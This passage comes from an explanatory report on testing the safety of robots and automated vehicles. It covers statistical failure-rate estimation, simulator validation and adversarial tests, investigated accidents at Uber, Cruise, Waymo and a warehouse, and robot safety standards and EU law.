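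If the testers had run 1,000 representative trips instead, they would have had a 98% chance of seeing no failures. That result would support an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, half the limit from the mixed tests, but the testers would probably not know that the robot is dangerous in the dark. The mixed tests are therefore much more useful for improving this robot, although representative trips are slightly better for measuring its failure rate.

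The estimate's accuracy also depends on the figure used for how often dark-aisle crossings occur. If that figure comes from a log with three such crossings in 30,000 trips, the 95% interval for the true frequency runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 10,000 trips, so the estimated failure rate could be from 0.4 to 6 per 100,000 trips. In a restaurant that dims its lights every evening, the failure rate might be far higher.

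### Importance sampling

Testers can apply the same correction to each test instead of each kind of situation. This is importance sampling. They choose situations from a distribution that favours dangerous ones, then give each result the weight

w = probability of the situation in real use / probability of the situation in the tests.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the total number of tests. In the restaurant example, each dark-aisle test has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and each ordinary trip has a weight of about 2. The weights of the hundred dark-aisle failures add up to 0.02, and dividing by 1,000 gives 2 in 100,000 again. One failure on an ordinary trip would have counted a hundred times as much as all the dark-aisle failures together.

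If the testers choose well, this method needs far fewer runs than random sampling. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer trained neural networks to choose the disturbances at each moment of a simulation (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024). In one test, a car approached a pedestrian at a crossing, and the true collision rate was about 5.9 in 100,000 runs, so random sampling would find only about three collisions in 50,000 runs. With 50,000 runs, their estimate was wrong by 9% on average, compared with 28% for random sampling.

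If the testers choose badly, they can get a precise but wrong answer. In another test by Delecki and colleagues, a controller had to keep upright a pendulum that could fall left or right. A rival method learned to sample falls in only one direction and underestimated the failure rate by about half. Its ten trials gave such similar answers that a tester who saw only those would have had no reason to suspect an error.

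Including some ordinary cases in the tests helps protect the estimate from failures that the search missed. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw a fraction α of their tests from the region where they expect failures and the rest from normal operation. The tests from normal operation can reveal a missed failure, and it won't distort the estimate too much because no test can have a weight above 1/(1 − α).

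One test of the method used a simulated quadrotor drone, which had to rise above 0.92 metres within a second, stay above that height and never exceed 1.5 metres. The test used a million runs, with α set to 0.15. The true failure rate was about 1.37%. At a confidence level of 99.9999%, the method gave an upper limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for random sampling. Random sampling already did quite well because failures were common enough for a million runs to include thousands of them. The method's advantage should matter more when failures are rarer or each run takes a lot of time or money, provided that the testers know where failures are likely.

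DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains the method for a general audience. (DNV is a certification company, and one of its researchers worked on the study.) It stresses that the limit holds only if the simulator is close enough to the real system and the testers have the right frequencies for normal operation. The 99.9999% confidence accounts only for chance in the sampling, so it doesn't mean that a real drone has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing more often than the limit.

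### Predicting the tests that nobody ran

Bayesian safety validation reduces the number of runs further by predicting the results of tests that nobody has run. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The researchers varied the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway, generated a simulated image for each combination, and counted a failure if the network missed the runway.

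Their method fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far. For any angle and distance, the surrogate gives a probability of failure and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. It then helps to choose the next tests in three ways:

1. One test goes where the surrogate is most uncertain, so that the search covers the whole range.
2. Another goes to the boundary between predicted passes and predicted failures, to locate it more exactly.
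3. A third goes inside the predicted failure region, at a point that is likely to occur in real use.

The first two choices also favour common situations at first and rarer ones later. After enough rounds, the testers estimate the overall failure rate by importance sampling on the surrogate, which runs much faster than the simulator. The same search also finds individual failures and the most likely one, so it meets all three aims of black-box testing.

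Moss and colleagues report more accurate estimates from orders of magnitude fewer samples, and say the method is supplementing the Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for the aircraft's machine-learning components. This is good evidence that engineers find the method practical, but it doesn't mean the agency accepted the resulting failure rate as proof of safety.

The main risk is that the surrogate is wrong between the points tested. Suppose the restaurant robot passes with aisles of 1.0 and 1.2 metres but fails at 1.1, where a table leg blocks its laser. A surrogate built without a test at 1.1 metres will probably predict a pass. In the drone study, Dietrich and colleagues used a similar surrogate to find the dangerous region, and it missed some of the failures. But they calculated the limit from actual simulator runs, so it remains valid even if the surrogate is poor,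 though it is less tight. When testers calculate the failure rate from the surrogate itself, its errors directly affect the result.

### What makes a stress test useful as evidence

A weighted estimate requires realistic cases. If a simulated guest runs at the robot at 12 metres per second, faster than almost any human sprinter, a collision adds practically nothing to the estimate because real guests would almost never do this. The cases of each kind must also be typical. The 20% failure rate in the dark aisle is correct only if the testers drew those crossings at random from realistic ones. If they searched for the worst crossings instead, the rate would be too high.

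Testers should also separate failures by severity. Suppose the robot brushed against a guest in 95 of the 100 dark-aisle failures and knocked a guest over in the other five. The estimated rate of serious failures in the dark is 5/500 × 1/10,000, or one per million trips, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 2.3 per million. A developer might accept the lighter contacts at their present rate and still decide that the robot needs a new sensor to prevent the falls.

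Developers looking for faults need a variety of failures more than a large number of them, because many failures can share one cause, as in the searches described earlier.

Coverage measures how much of the range of situations the tests have reached, but it depends on how the testers divide that range. Suppose they divide aisle width into four bands and walking speed into five, and run one test in each of the 20 combinations. Coverage is 100%. If they split every band in half, there are 80 combinations and the same tests cover only 25%. Testers can use low coverage to find situations they have not tested, but Zhao and colleagues point out that even full coverage does not provide an estimate of the remaining risk.

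Repeating a test helps testers estimate how often the robot fails, as well as debug it. If the robot collides in one of 20 repetitions of a situation, its failure rate there is about 5%. Testers who stopped at the first collision and recorded the situation as a failure would put the rate at 100%.

When real failures are rare, the oracle's errors can easily outnumber them. If an oracle wrongly reports a collision on 1 ordinary trip in 1,000, the estimated failure rate will be about 0.1%, fifty times the rate of 2 in 100,000 in the example. Testers can remove these false alarms by checking each reported failure by hand, but they also need to review a sample of the passes to look for collisions that the oracle missed.

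### Checking the simulator against the road

Most weighted estimates come from simulation because real robots can't complete enough runs. Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check of whether the failure rate in a simulator is nearly the same as the rate on the road. They illustrate it with invented figures for near-misses, which happen often enough to be counted.

In one example, a vehicle has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The calculation gives only about 83%, so the simulator fails the check. Doubling the simulated runs to 4,000 produces 102 near-misses and raises the confidence to about 91%, still short of 95%. The testers then improve the simulator and get 58 near-misses in 2,000 new runs, which is just enough to pass.

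The example also shows how weak such a check can be. If the 4,000 runs include the first 2,000, the old simulator produced 57 near-misses in its second 2,000 runs, almost the same as the 58 from the improved one, so the improvement could be due to chance. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is also large when the rate is about 3%, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relative error often matters more in real safety cases.

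After the check, the testers run 50,000 simulations and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval is much narrower than the real data justify. Seventeen near-misses in 500 real scenarios are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 2% to 5.4%. More simulation can't reduce that uncertainty unless the testers have other reasons to trust the simulator.

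Comparing simulated results with real ones hardly works as a check on the simulator when failures are rare. If a vehicle crashes in 1 real scenario out of 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 real scenarios will include no crash. A simulator in which the vehicle never crashes would then match the real results exactly. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that testers also need evidence about the simulator's physical models and how well its developers built it.

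A robot can also fail equally often in simulation and on hardware, but in different ways. It might hit chairs in simulation as often as it hits glass doors in reality. Testers therefore also need to compare individual failures, by recreating simulated ones on hardware and real ones in simulation.

### Is one adversarial test better than another?

Developers of adversarial tests often claim that their method finds failures faster than others or is harder to pass. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) question both claims in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*.

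The first proof shows that if two methods choose from the same set of situations and differ only in the order or frequency of their choices, both find failures equally fast on average over all possible robots. Suppose, for example, that there are three situations and the robot either passes or fails in each, which gives eight possible robots. If all eight are equally plausible, each untested situation has a 50% chance of causing a failure, whatever happened in the earlier tests, so no order of testing can be better than any other.

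The proof assumes that every conceivable robot is equally likely, including ones that behave without any pattern. Real robots obey physics, and their failures tend to cluster. The classifier that predicted GR00T's failures, for example, would not have worked if those failures had followed no pattern. Weng and colleagues accept that real robots are never complete black boxes and that successful adversarial tests don't contradict their result. The theorem therefore rules out a method that is best for every possible robot, but not one that works well for most of the robots people build.

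Their experiments are more useful in practice. They pushed a simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot, while it walked under the control of two different programs. The programs were vulnerable to pushes from different directions, so a test that concentrated on one direction would quickly make one program fall but take longer to find failures in the other. Weaker pushes were sometimes harder to survive than stronger ones. In one condition, the robot stayed up when pushed sideways at 20 newtons but fell at 10, so a tester who tried only the stronger push would have missed the failure.

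Researchers compared five ways of controlling a car that drives in front of the tested car and tries to cause a collision. A learned program caused the highest share of failures, but it missed some that the others found. In one run, it moved into the tested car's lane and braked so early that the tested car could stop. A simpler program waited longer before doing the same and caused a crash. So a car that passes the test with the highest failure rate may still fail one that seems easier.

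Weng and colleagues call test A more aggressive than test B only if the car is almost always safe against B in every starting situation where it is almost always safe against A. By this standard, none of the three strongest methods was more aggressive than the other two. Testers can reasonably use several methods and report which situations each one covers, as well as the failure rates.

### Tuning a robot to its tests

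Once developers have repaired a robot to pass a set of tests, its score on those tests no longer shows how it would do in similar situations. For example, they could get the restaurant robot to pass all 500 dark-aisle tests by fixing its vision in poor light, or just by making it slow down near a pillar that appears in those tests.

Retraining π0.5 led to a milder form of this problem, because the model improved far more on scenes from the search that supplied its training data than on scenes from other searches.

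Developers can guard against this by holding back some tests until after the repairs. If the robot passes 60 new dark-aisle tests, drawn at random from realistic crossings, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in such crossings is about 5%. With one such crossing in 10,000 trips, the dark aisle would then contribute at most about 5 failures per million trips. But if the robot fails some of the new tests and the developers repair it again, they need another set for the next estimate, because those tests have become part of the tuning.

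New tests from the same generator may miss the same hazards as the earlier ones. A simulator with only one kind of floor can produce any number of new aisles without showing that the robot slips on wet tiles. At least some of the final tests should come from people who did not build the generator, or from situations the robot has met in real use.

Old tests are still useful for regression checks, but if they were designed to make the previous program fail, they make a new program look better than it is, as the ANYmal comparison showed.

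## Which dangerous failures appeared only after robots were in use?

Developers sometimes learn of a hazard only after a robot in use has hurt someone or nearly done so. Official investigations describe a few such cases in enough detail to judge whether a test could have exposed the fault beforehand. Inadequate testing was rarely the only failure, however. In some cases, people did not supervise the robot as they were meant to, a workplace tolerated a recurring fault, or a company gave regulators an incomplete account, and better tests of the robot would not have corrected those failings.

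### Tempe: a pedestrian with a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that Uber's cars had driven the same 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times before the collision. Across all its test sites, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The 50,000 loops total only about 560,000 miles. At the US average for human drivers, one would expect about 0.006 deaths over that distance, so this record provided almost no evidence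 about the risk of fatal crashes.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. The software then kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
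| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to work out which way she was moving, so it usually treated her as stationary after a change. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

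Uber had limited the car's automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) needs about 42 metres to stop, the distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The car could therefore have stopped in time if the software had predicted the pedestrian's path within three and a half seconds of detecting her.

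By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop within the software's braking limits. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms, and gave the operator no warning during that time. It then sounded an alert but planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

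A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road would probably have exposed the fault. The same test without the bicycle might well have missed it, because the software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Testers who worked only from the requirements might not have run either test, because the NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. Testers could also have replayed recorded sensor data and checked that an object keeps its history when its label changes.

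Supervision also failed, which the NTSB named as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, less than five months earlier according to Fortune (2019), and rarely checked the video that would have shown inattention. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency".

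Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its braking system with 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

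After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent a collision. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available again, restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This result is encouraging, but Uber produced it itself, for a crash it already knew about.

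### San Francisco: after the first impact

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour, Smart Cities Dive reports. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise had been running its service in the city since summer 2022, and people had complained about stranded cars and erratic driving almost from the start.

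Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Unlike Uber's software, the taxi's software accurately classified and tracked the pedestrian before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that after this collision, the software misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. As a result, the taxi carried on instead of making an emergency stop.

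Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a stationary car can block traffic, as Waymo's taxis did in the San Francisco power cut. But pulling over is dangerous if someone is under the car. A test for this would need an invariant such as "after contact with a person, the car does not move until someone has confirmed where the person is".

Many automated searches would have missed the fault because they end each run at the first collision. Exponent found that the taxi could not have predicted the initial accident, so testers might have dismissed a run that reproduced it as an unavoidable crash. They could have tested for the fault without thinking of the whole chain of events, by starting with a dummy already under a stationary car and checking whether the car moved.

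Cruise also failed to tell regulators about the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise itself said one reason was that it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that Cruise said it had tried to send regulators the full 45-second video but that only part of it went through because of "internet connectivity issues". A regulator that sees only the first impact may conclude that the car was merely caught up in someone else's crash.

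Cruise stopped all driving operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, nine executives left, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

The public evidence on this case is less independent than the NTSB's report on Tempe. Cruise commissioned both the technical analysis and a review of its own conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM. Koopman (2024), whose study is based on the two reports, notes that the published technical analysis is redacted.

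### School buses and a software update

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, and wait until the signals are off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past while children were getting on or off.

Waymo had far fewer crashes than human drivers over a long distance. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. But most of those miles could not have revealed this fault, because the software that caused it came later.

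Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting taxi was obstructing the school bus, and the older feature then moved the taxi on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

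Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet drove about two million miles a week and the release was in wide use from mid-September, so this is roughly one citation per 1.5 million miles. A road trial of a million miles would therefore have had about an even chance of producing no citation. Violations were probably more frequent than citations, since police don't see them all. A trial in July would have been even less useful, because most schools are closed then.

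A scenario test would have been much more efficient, but it had to continue after the taxi stopped, since a test that ended there would have passed the faulty release. Testers needed to leave the bus's lights flashing for another minute or so while varying its position and the surrounding traffic. They could also have run the old and new releases through the same scenes and compared the results, as researchers did with two aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Waymo's recall report doesn't describe the tests that the August release had passed, so it is unclear whether the company lacked such a test or had one that missed the combination of conditions that triggered the fault.

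Waymo sent a software correction to the fleet between 5 and 17 November, after what it called successful validation. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions, but the violations continued, and at least one involved human error.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a remote employee whether the bus had active signals. The employee, in Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop signs. This account comes from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The failure was in the taxi's supervision, so testing the driving software alone would have missed it. Waymo could have tested its employees on recorded scenes with known answers. It could also have checked whether one wrong answer could override what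 the car's cameras showed.

NHTSA later opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction was supposedly complete. Waymo says in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. This suggests later changes helped, but NHTSA has to establish what caused the incidents after the recall.

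Waymo also maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true, as five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident, but the August release gave every car in the fleet the same fault.

Two further recalls in 2026 involved other rare conditions. In one, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. In the other, they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy for the second fault. A developer can therefore narrow the operational design domain to reduce a risk before it corrects the software.

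### A forklift that restarted by itself

In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old worker in the warehouse of a water bottling company in Washington State. The forklift navigated by laser and had sensors to detect people and objects in its path. When the sensors detected something, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm, then restarted automatically once the obstacle was gone.

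*Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), from Washington State's Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) Program, reconstructs a worker's death from preliminary data. Strips of plastic often tore off the pallets, stuck to the vehicle's forks and set off the alarm. Investigators believe that the worker reached under the raised forks to remove a strip, probably bending or kneeling outside the area that the sensors covered. When he removed it, the sensors no longer detected an obstacle, and the forks came down on him.

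The forklift could easily have passed an ordinary acceptance test with this behaviour if the requirement was to stop for an obstacle and resume when the path was clear. In a stress test, testers would have put a dummy under the raised forks, outside the sensors' field, and then removed the plastic. They had reason to think of this case, because workers routinely clear obstacles and have to get close to the machine to do it.

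The manufacturer's manual told workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, after which someone had to reset the vehicle by hand. The vehicle also had warning signs. But the procedure depended on workers taking an extra step every time a common problem occurred. The investigators recommended training specific to these vehicles, regular refreshers and spot checks. Better pallet wrapping or more frequent cleaning of the forks might also have reduced the number of alarms. A design that always required a manual restart would have protected a worker who forgot to press the stop.

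The same programme documented two serious injuries with remote-controlled demolition robots. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe both in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*. One operator was moving the machine's cable when he bumped the controller on his waist against the machine, which moved and pinned him against a wall. Another was pressing the machine's tool into concrete when the machine shifted and one of its stabilising legs crushed his foot. Testers could reproduce both situations without anyone nearby, by simulating an accidental press of the controls and by pushing the tool until a leg lifts off the ground.

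The forklift, the Cruise taxi and Waymo's taxis all stopped, then moved again too soon. Testers who treat a stop as the end of a run would miss this kind of failure. They should also test what makes the robot start again, who can authorise a restart, and whether a person could be where the sensors can't detect them.

### Humanoid robots in public

Even stopping a two-legged robot can be dangerous, because it can fall on someone when it loses power. Some humanoid robots weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms). Neura Robotics says its 176-pound model tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. An independent test would have to check this on slopes, in mid-step and while the robot is carrying something, with dummies at different distances.

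There is little public evidence about accidents with these robots. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint mentions two incidents that spread online in 2026. In China, a humanoid kicked a small child during a performance, and elsewhere one danced uncontrollably in a restaurant. The article doesn't give a cause for either incident or describe any injuries. The robot could have kicked the child because it failed to detect them, because it was following a fixed dance routine without any detection, or because the organiser let the audience stand too close. Each cause would call for a different test, though the main remedy for the last would be a barrier.

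Manufacturers told the newspaper that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid robot. But few of these robots are in workplaces yet, and some work behind barriers. One robot made by Agility, for example, works inside a plexiglass cage at a car-parts factory. The lack of known injuries is therefore weak evidence that humanoids are safe when they share a room with people.

### What accident reports can't show

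These cases are useful for finding missing tests, but not for estimating how often robots fail, because we selected cases in which something went wrong. If developers catch ten similar faults before release and miss one, the public usually hears only about the one they missed, so we can't use accidents to calculate what share of faults testing catches.

We also rarely know how often people were exposed to the hazard. After the Tempe crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians near the site in one day, probably more than usual because of a musical event nearby. We can't tell from that count how many people had crossed in front of an Uber car during its 50,000 loops. At the bottling plant, one death in a year would be one in about 3,650 attempts if workers reached under the forks ten times a day, but one in 12 if they did so once a month.

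Some failures are much easier to notice than others. The Austin school bus in the January incident had cameras that recorded passing vehicles, and a media report prompted NHTSA's original investigation. A warehouse robot that nearly hits someone may leave no public record. Schoonover and colleagues note that US injury data have no standard codes for robots, so investigators in Washington search for keywords and rely partly on inspectors' reports.

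News coverage can add errors. Luu read five stories about the Quinn Emanuel report on Cruise, skimmed the report, and judged that four of the stories were probably written by people who had not read it. The two humanoid incidents have no comparable report to check the coverage against.

The right test looks obvious after an accident. A dummy with a bicycle, a person under a car and a bus that keeps its lights on for another minute are all easy to test, but before the accidents they were a few possibilities among thousands. To judge whether a developer was careless, an investigator needs the test plan from before the accident, the reasons for leaving cases out, and any earlier warnings. By this standard, the case against the bottling plant's arrangements is fairly strong, because employees already knew that the plastic often set off the alarms. The published record isn't detailed enough to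 judge the August release of Waymo's software.

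## What do safety standards and regulators require beyond a successful demonstration?

Safety standards are meant to get manufacturers to find gaps in their testing before an accident exposes them. Manufacturers start by identifying the ways a robot could hurt someone, and a demonstration that it can do its job comes late and counts for fairly little. Standards are voluntary, but Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told a conference on humanoid robots that companies have to comply once customers or regulators demand certification (ZDNet Korea, 2026).

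### From hazards to monitoring

For the restaurant robot, the usual order would be:

1. Identify the hazards. Engineers list the ways the robot could hurt someone, including during cleaning and foreseeable misuse, and judge how likely and how severe each would be. Hot soup might spill on a child, for example.
2. Reduce the risk by design. They could lower the tray, put lids on the bowls and fit weaker motors.
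3. Add protective functions for the risks that remain, such as a scanner that stops the wheels.
4. Verify each function separately against its specification. Testers cover the scanner, cut a wire and measure the stopping distance with a full tray.
5. Validate the whole robot, which means checking that it is safe for its real use, in a furnished dining room with the people who will work beside it.
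6. Tell users about the remaining risks, monitor the robot in service and correct what the monitoring reveals.

Warnings come after design because they work only if people follow them every time, as the death at the bottling plant showed.

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, follows much the same order. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers risk assessment, then design and protective functions, then verification, validation and information for users. Part 1 applies to the robot alone, while Part 2 applies to the finished application. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" and uses "collaborative" only for applications, because the same arm might be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a knife.

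### Why the task software can be fallible

Suppose a scanner cuts the power to a factory arm as soon as somebody enters a marked area, and the arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the area extends at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's reach, plus a margin for outstretched hands and measurement error, the arm will have stopped by the time the person reaches it, regardless of what its task software was doing.

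The safety claim then depends mainly on whether the scanner reacts and how long the arm takes to stop, and testers can measure both. Part 1 includes a mandatory method for measuring stopping time and distance. It also covers functions that keep them within a limit, which matters because a heavier load can make an arm slower to stop. If the arm took 0.7 seconds to stop, the person would cover 1.12 metres, more than the 0.8-metre margin.

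A separate speed monitor works in a similar way. With its own sensor, it would probably have stopped the robot whose speed check failed on a NaN reading.

Standards also set numerical targets for how reliable these functions must be. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A dangerous failure here is one that would keep the stop from working, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the 2025 edition spells out requirements that were previously implied.

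The restaurant chain needed 3 million hours without a serious accident to support a claimed rate of one per million hours. The maker of a stop circuit can rely largely on calculation instead, because the circuit has few parts and their failure rates are known. Suppose the circuit has two channels, either of which can stop the arm. Each fails dangerously about once per 100,000 hours, and a daily self-test would detect the failure. If the channels fail independently, both will fail on the same day only about once per 400 million hours. If 2% of failures affect both channels at once, perhaps because the cabinet overheats, both will fail together about once per 5 million hours.

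Shared causes of failure therefore matter most, as Butler and Finelli warned about multiple versions of a program. Engineers can look for these causes in a simple circuit and estimate how often they occur, but they have no comparable method for a learned policy with billions of parameters.

The method still depends on the scanner covering everywhere a person could be and on the robot not restarting too soon. The forklift failed on both points. Part 1 has requirements for unexpected start-up and for restarting after a stop, but driverless forklifts come under a different standard, ISO 3691-4.

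Stopping a robot whenever someone comes near works best where people can stay out of the way, and ISO 10218 covers only workplaces closed to the public. A restaurant robot that stopped whenever anyone was within 0.8 metres could not get past occupied tables. The robot has to judge which guests are in its path, which makes its protective functions more complicated and harder to verify.

### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

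Cutting the power is a poor way to protect people from a balancing robot, because the robot may fall on them. To stop safely, it has to keep its motors, sensors and balance software running until it has knelt or sat down. The protective function then includes much of the robot, so it is harder to verify than a scanner and a pair of relays, and it fails if the balance software crashes.

Mint reports that Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data and determines whether the robot can keep working. The system may let robots work closer to people, but software that interprets a scene is much harder to verify than a scanner. Dexmate instead puts its robots' batteries and electronics in a wheeled base so that the robots can stop without tipping over.

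No published ISO standard covers mobile balancing robots in industry. BSI explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, excludes industrial workplaces. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill this gap. ZDNet Korea reports that the project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for about May 2028.

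The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, had reached committee consultation by June 2026. It covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid waiter. A second part, on applications, is planned.

### Harm without a broken part

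In Tempe, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian, and the software discarded her earlier positions, as its developers had designed it to do. ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard published in 2022, covers this kind of harm, which occurs without any component failing. Such harm can result from a sensor's limits, an incomplete specification or foreseeable misuse.

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the restaurant robot, an open aisle is known and safe, and a dark aisle is known and hazardous. A glass partition that nobody has thought about is unknown and hazardous. Developers have to evaluate the known hazards, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Once they find the partition, it becomes a known hazard, and a new sensor may make it safe.

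Developers can estimate how often they will meet new kinds of hazard, even though they can't list them in advance. The Good-Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If five kinds of hazard have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 trips, the chance that the next trip will reveal a new kind is about 5 in 10,000. The estimate assumes that future trips resemble past ones, and it doesn't show how serious a new hazard will be.

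UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case. Suppose the restaurant developer claims that the robot rarely endangers children behind chairs. The evidence might be tests with a dummy and a log of how often children sit there, and the argument has to explain why both are good enough to support the claim. UL 4600 lists many topics to consider but doesn't prescribe a set of tests or a pass mark.

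It also requires developers to keep checking the safety case against experience. If the developer assumed that a robot would encounter a child behind a chair once per 10,000 trips, but the logged rate is once per 500, the risk from this hazard is 20 times higher than claimed. The developer then needs to revise the case, even if the robot has hurt nobody.

ISO 13482 fits the restaurant robot more closely. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots and requires manufacturers to keep wrong autonomous decisions from causing unacceptable risk. They can make the decisions more reliable or limit the harm from a wrong one, for instance by making the robot slow and light. The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, explicitly includes commercial robots and addresses the conditions for physical contact with people. It entered the final approval stage in July 2025 and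 was still there in June 2026, so it had not yet replaced the 2014 edition.

### What the law required in late 2026

In the European Union, the 2006 Machinery Directive applies until Regulation 2023/1230 replaces it on 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. Manufacturers must show that a machine meets essential safety requirements when people use it as intended or in ways the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. European standards provide most of the technical details. Outside bodies must assess some high-risk products, including certain safety components that use machine learning.

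KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an EU law published on 24 July 2026 moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

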